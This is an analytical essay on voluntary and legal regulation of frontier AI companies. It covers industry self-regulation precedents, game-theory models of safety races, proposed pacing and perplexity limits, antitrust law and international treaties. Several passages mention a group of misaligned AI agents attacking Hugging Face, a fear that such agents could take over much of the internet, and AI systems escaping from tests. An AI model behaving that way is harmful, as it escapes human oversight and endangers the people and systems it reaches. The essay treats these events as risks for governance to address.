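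| Getting evidence | It can demand records and testimony from members | Members provide what they have agreed to |
| Punishing a breach | It can fine members, or expel them and so put them out of business | It can collect agreed payments or withdraw a certificate |
| Answering to the public | The SEC reviews its rules and penalties | No public supervisor under the September plan |

An industry authority's other powers, such as fines, depend on its power to exclude firms from the market. A broker pays a FINRA fine because it otherwise couldn't trade with the public. An AI developer fined by a voluntary authority could leave and keep selling its models, unless its contract still required it to pay or its customers insisted on membership.

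Legal powers have not guaranteed strict enforcement. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 firms qualified. SLCG's clients may benefit from a harsher view of brokers, but it is still suspicious that FINRA did not use a power it had wanted.

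FINRA's protection against capture by its members may also weaken. Its board must have more public members than industry members, but FINRA has asked the SEC to approve an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The existing rule dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from financial history that bodies like FINRA can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

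Hassabis's final stage would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, but Congress has made a similar arrangement for the electricity grid, which moved from voluntary to compulsory standards. The industry's reliability council, founded in 1968, relied on voluntary standards. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated those standards. Congress responded in 2005 by authorising compulsory standards, backed by fines and federal supervision. They took effect in 2007, nearly 40 years after the council was founded.

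### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is one of the best-studied examples of self-regulation. The industry's main trade association required its members to adopt it after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The programme set out management practices for areas such as pollution and emergency planning. For its first decade, it had no compulsory outside audits, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

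Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that US factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

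Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later also found that the programme failed to reduce pollution, but in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) they estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI standard should work best at preventing failures that hurt the developer, such as theft of its models, and worst at preventing harm to other people.

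The usual counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US reactor operators set up in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every operator is a member. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. These improvements can't all be credited to INPO, since operators also earned more by running their plants well, and there were no non-members to compare them with.

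Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear operators listened to INPO. Another accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. Its pressure worked only after the commission shut the plant down in 1987, having learned that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left.

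AI developers share some features with each industry:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not compulsory | Regular, by INPO and other operators | The accord requires an auditor but sets no date for a report |
| Penalty for a poor performer | None in practice | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs | None announced |
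| Regulator behind the scheme | Could enforce pollution law, but not the programme | Could close a plant | In the US, no power yet to license or block models |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak, since most had local monopolies | Very strong |
| Damage from one member's failure | Some, to the industry's reputation | Severe for every operator | Growing, as the lawsuits over several companies' agents suggest |

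INPO also shows that an unpublished report can work if its readers have power over the company. The accord also keeps its report confidential, but sends it to the company's own directors, with no rival executives or regulator to press them.

Insurance gave INPO further leverage. The operators' joint insurer required membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade cost an operator money even without an accident. AI companies have no comparable scheme. One would probably cover only smaller losses, since Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity.

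A government could similarly buy only from developers that pass an audit. In the clearest recent example of purchasing power in AI, however, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

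## Getting rivals to keep a promise together

A company may want to keep a promise and still break it because its competitors won't hold back. If it tests a model for eight weeks while a rival does no testing, the rival reaches the market first and takes its customers. Audits and fines can deter companies from breaking a promise. Another approach is to give each company good reason to believe that the others will hold back too, so that it expects to lose less business by keeping the promise.

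### A race between two companies

Companies A and B each promise eight weeks of testing before a release. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars:

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 140 |
| A skips the tests | A earns 140, B earns 20 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

A earns $40 million more by skipping testing if B tests, and $60 million more if B skips. A therefore skips no matter what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with $80 million, although each would have earned $100 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

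Now add a penalty of $100 million for any company that someone catches skipping the tests. The result depends on the chance *p* that someone detects the breach and acts on it:

| Chance *p* | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Under $40 million | Both skip |
| 40% to 60% | $40 million to $60 million | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Above 60% | Over $60 million | Both test |

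If *p* is 50%, A expects $90 million from skipping while B tests ($140 million minus $50 million), which is less than the $100 million it earns by testing. But if B skips, A expects $30 million from skipping and only $20 million from testing. The promise becomes stable once *p* passes 40%, because neither company then wants to be the first to break it. *p* must exceed 60% before a company will keep its promise even if its rival doesn't. Between 40% and 60%, a false rumour that B has stopped testing could make A stop too, so reliable information about rivals is as important as the penalty.

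The threat of retaliation can replace the penalty if A and B expect to keep releasing models. Suppose each threatens to stop testing for good if the other skips testing once. A breach then earns $40 million immediately and costs $20 million on every later release, so it pays only if the company expects fewer than two later releases. The threat works only if each company can see whether the other tested. It also fails if a single release could put one company permanently ahead, because the other would have no way to retaliate.

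### A model of voluntary safety commitments

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general model of an AI race, in which two teams compete over many rounds for a large final prize. A safe team spends money and time on precautions in every round. An unsafe team never takes precautions, so it works faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains.

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), the teams also earn money along the way, divided in proportion to their speed. If the market is worth 100 per round and the unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as the safe team, the unsafe team gets 60 and the safe team gets 40, minus the cost of its precautions. Teams tend to copy whichever approach earns more, so that approach spreads.

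If the final prize is much larger than the other income, an unsafe speed of 1.5 produces three zones:

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

The lower boundary is where the extra speed stops making up for the risk. Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones only if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, so the risk must be below one third. The upper boundary is higher because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a safe team averages a quarter of the prize and an unsafe team averages 1.125 × (1 − risk) of it, after adjusting for speed. A safe team therefore does better than an unsafe one only when the risk is above about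 78%.

Punishing every unsafe team can help in the middle zone. In the low-risk zone, it slows work that would have left the group better off, which the researchers call over-regulation. A regulator who doesn't know the risk can't tell which zone applies.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added a choice for two teams to agree to work safely and accept punishment if they break the agreement, or to stay out and face no punishment. The agreement exists only if both teams join, so a careful team isn't bound while its opponent remains free to race. In every type of short race in the study, this arrangement produced the better result for the group, whether the other team or an institution did the punishing.

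Commitments are most clearly better than general sanctions when the risk is low or unknown, because teams with good reason to work fast can decline to sign. If a regulator knew the risk was in the middle zone, general sanctions would have the advantage of covering teams that refuse to sign. Rewards are another option. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* found that paying safe teams could speed them up without causing over-regulation.

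The model leaves out several things that matter for frontier AI. Most seriously, "better for the group" means better for the teams. In the basic version, an unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster but no bystanders are harmed, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If the disaster could kill thousands of people, the low-risk zone would shrink to almost nothing, leaving little of the main argument against general sanctions. In a supplement, Han and colleagues do examine disasters that affect everyone.

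The 2021 model also assumes that someone will punish violators, although most AI pledges have no such enforcer, and that teams can't rewrite their promises. Its teams are evenly matched, unlike AI companies. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work in which some participants have far more connections and influence than others. In that work, individual and group interests conflicted much less, which reduced the need for regulation.

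### Promises that depend on what others do

A company can protect itself by making a conditional promise, in effect "we will if they will". Some existing safety frameworks contain the opposite, a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. A conditional promise to hold back might read:

> Company X will not train a model beyond limit L as long as at least three of the four other largest developers have made the same promise and Auditor Y confirms every three months that they are keeping it.

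The first company to sign gives up nothing until enough others join, so no one has to go first alone. The promise needs three things to work:

- The companies need a shared measure, so that L means the same at each of them. If each chose its own test, all of them could say they were below the limit.
- They need a way to verify the result. A's promise depends on what B does, so A needs evidence about B, and B will not want to give A its trade secrets. An auditor who sees both companies' records and reports only whether each is below the limit can solve this.
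- They need a rule for companies that stay out. The signatories could resume training when an outsider comes close to the limit, but then one outsider could end the agreement for everyone. They could instead make staying out expensive, for example by persuading large customers to buy only from signatories.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least 11 states, representing two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that did not join.

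### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

The chief executive of Anthropic proposed a plan of this kind in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

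1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That is a sensible place to start, because evaluators inside each company could later provide the verification that the second step needs. The second step is conditional, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it are "legally challenging" and need government support.

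The other large developers responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. However, endorsing a slower pace does not commit a company to any particular speed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His objection applies more to a limit on how fast companies can improve, which preserves the leader's lead, than to a limit on the level they can reach. The second kind lets the others catch up, so a leader that proposes it gives up more.

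By November Amodei was putting more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A law would bind American companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, but not Chinese companies.

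### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure that companies could share (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment. The better it predicts, the lower its perplexity.

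Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on geometric average, and 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

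He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

The limit would have to come soon to have much effect. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

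#### Whether the measure can be shared

OpenAI measures its loss on its own private code, and other companies use their own. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one splits the average word into 1.5 tokens and the other into 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model and allow the first, although neither is better.

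This problem looks solvable. Companies could measure loss per character, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The texts would have to stay secret so that no company could train on them.

#### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. Loss describes a model after pretraining. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Some of his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

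| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise noticed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. For most of that period, a limit on loss would have barely restrained OpenAI.

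Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capabilities at the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as those of the best models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, which would still be a large effect for a voluntary agreement. Ivanov is unsure that it does hold, especially if a limit led companies to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

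#### Gaming the measure

A company that wants to stay within the limit has a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its measured perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but others would be harder to spot. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

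Unused research creates a different problem. If a company keeps finding better training methods that the limit prevents it from using, it could advance very quickly once it broke the agreement or the limit ended. In the two-company game, the gain from a breach then grows every month, so a penalty that was large enough at the start might be too small a year later. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research on pretraining methods too, though research is harder to observe than a large training run.

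They still favour the proposal, even as it stands, provided a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. Pachocki didn't name one. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, and The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in their essay either.

Anthropic's approach is stronger on verification but has no single number that could serve as a limit. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power, with embedded evaluators monitoring the figures. One agreement could combine the two approaches, with a limit on pretraining loss, another on the abilities of finished models, and evaluators inside each company to check both. By 7 December neither company had announced a limit that it would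 observe.

### When an agreement between rivals may be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as unlawful without examining their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety cooperation can fall on either side:

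| What the companies do | Likely risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Each decides by itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They warn each other about security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| They write a common testing standard that anyone may use | Usually low |
| They agree not to train beyond a certain capability | High, because they limit how far their products can improve |
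| They agree on when to release products | Very high |

A good motive does not fully protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement by saying that competition leads them to neglect safety.

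Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the United States sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their systems cleaned diesel exhaust. The carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies want to hold back technology that might harm it. That difference could influence a regulator, but the AI companies would still be agreeing with their rivals to hold back technology.

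#### The consumers' lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

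The plaintiffs argue that paying subscribers may lose out if the products improve more slowly, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) also reports. They do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies reached an agreement rather than merely expressing similar opinions. This could be difficult, since none of the public statements specified how much anyone would slow down. A signed limit on perplexity would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

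The plaintiffs want triple damages, which the Clayton Act, another competition law, lets private parties claim for violations of the Sherman Act. In the game above, each company gets $100 million if both test and $80 million if both race. If each expected an agreement to cost it $30 million in lawsuits, the agreement would leave it with only $70 million, so neither would sign.

#### Exemptions and alternatives

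AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion has some basis, because a broad exemption could also protect agreements that keep prices high or new competitors out.

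The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether rivals who slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many thought the antitrust agencies should explain what they would allow. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert wanted regulation in advance instead, and another was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

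A review letter would help, but it wouldn't stop consumers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects research ventures and standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government. It could cover a group that writes shared tests, but probably not an agreement to stop training. The safest way to stop training is for a statute or regulator to set the limit, because each company would then be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

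### Agreements between states

Governments can bind their own companies, but they face the same problem with each other. If the United States limited its developers and China did not, American restraint might only change who leads. No court can reliably force a powerful state to pay a penalty, so an agreement between states depends even more on verification.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international AI principles to come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent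 checks and beneficial use.

One advantage of the G20 is that both the United States and China belong to it. But its declarations don't legally bind its members, and a sentence such as "humans must keep control" would leave most of the five questions open. The parts on incidents and independent checks are more promising. For example, a compact could require each government to name the body that inspects its AI developers, and to tell the other governments within 72 hours when an AI system escapes from a test.

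#### A draft treaty with verification

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, have written a much stricter text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would regulate training by the number of computing operations:

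| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on computing power is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that limit. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training new models on the scale of today's most advanced ones, though people could keep using existing models.

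Verification relies on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Any group equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips. Governments would also use intelligence agencies, electricity records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find hidden facilities.

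A limit on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve, since the same number of operations then produces a more capable model. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research. This is probably the hardest part to verify, because a few researchers can develop a better method on ordinary computers, without the noticeable electricity use of a data centre.

Under the draft, the coalition would offer states security and access to AI for permitted uses if they joined, and could impose sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without wider enforcement might last a couple of years.

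Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. Whether the treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mainly on how likely companies are to make superhuman AI safe in time. Scher and colleagues think companies are not on track to do so, while Amodei believes that careful companies can succeed if they slow down.

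Actual cooperation between the two countries is far more modest. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it wouldn't require either to limit what its companies build.
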